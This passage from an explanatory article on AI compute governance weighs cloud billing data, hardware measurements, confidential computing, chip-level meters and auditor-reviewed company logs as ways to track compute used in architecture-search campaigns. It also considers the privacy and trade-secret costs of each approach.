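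One part of a campaign could still be recorded in another company's log. If the agent that runs a search uses that company's model, the tokens appear there as service to a customer.

### Privacy and trade secrets

The two proposals would give confidential information to different parties. Cloud providers don't normally look at customers' code or data, and Heim and colleagues don't want to change that. Their scheme uses only bills and hardware measurements, so a provider can't tell whether a workload is a search. They warn that some measurements might still reveal details of a customer's data.

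They see a possible solution in confidential computing, in which a protected part of the chip certifies a fact about a job without revealing anything else. A developer could in principle prove how much compute a job used, or which dataset. NVIDIA's H100 already has the protected part, but nobody has fully tested the method on real workloads. Chips with built-in meters for counting operations are further off. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years before enough chips have them. A meter would remove the need to guess utilisation, but it wouldn't show whether two jobs belonged to the same search.

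Sensitive information in a company-wide log leaves the company only through the auditor, who needs to see code, datasets and who started each workload. For a design campaign, the auditor would see every architecture the company tried, which is far more than the itemised report proposed by Casper and colleagues would disclose. Auditors of company accounts handle secrets of comparable value, so this is more a reason for strict rules on auditors than a reason to reject the log. A law could also limit auditors to disclosing a few numbers per campaign, such as total GPU-hours, the number of trials and the size of the largest trial.
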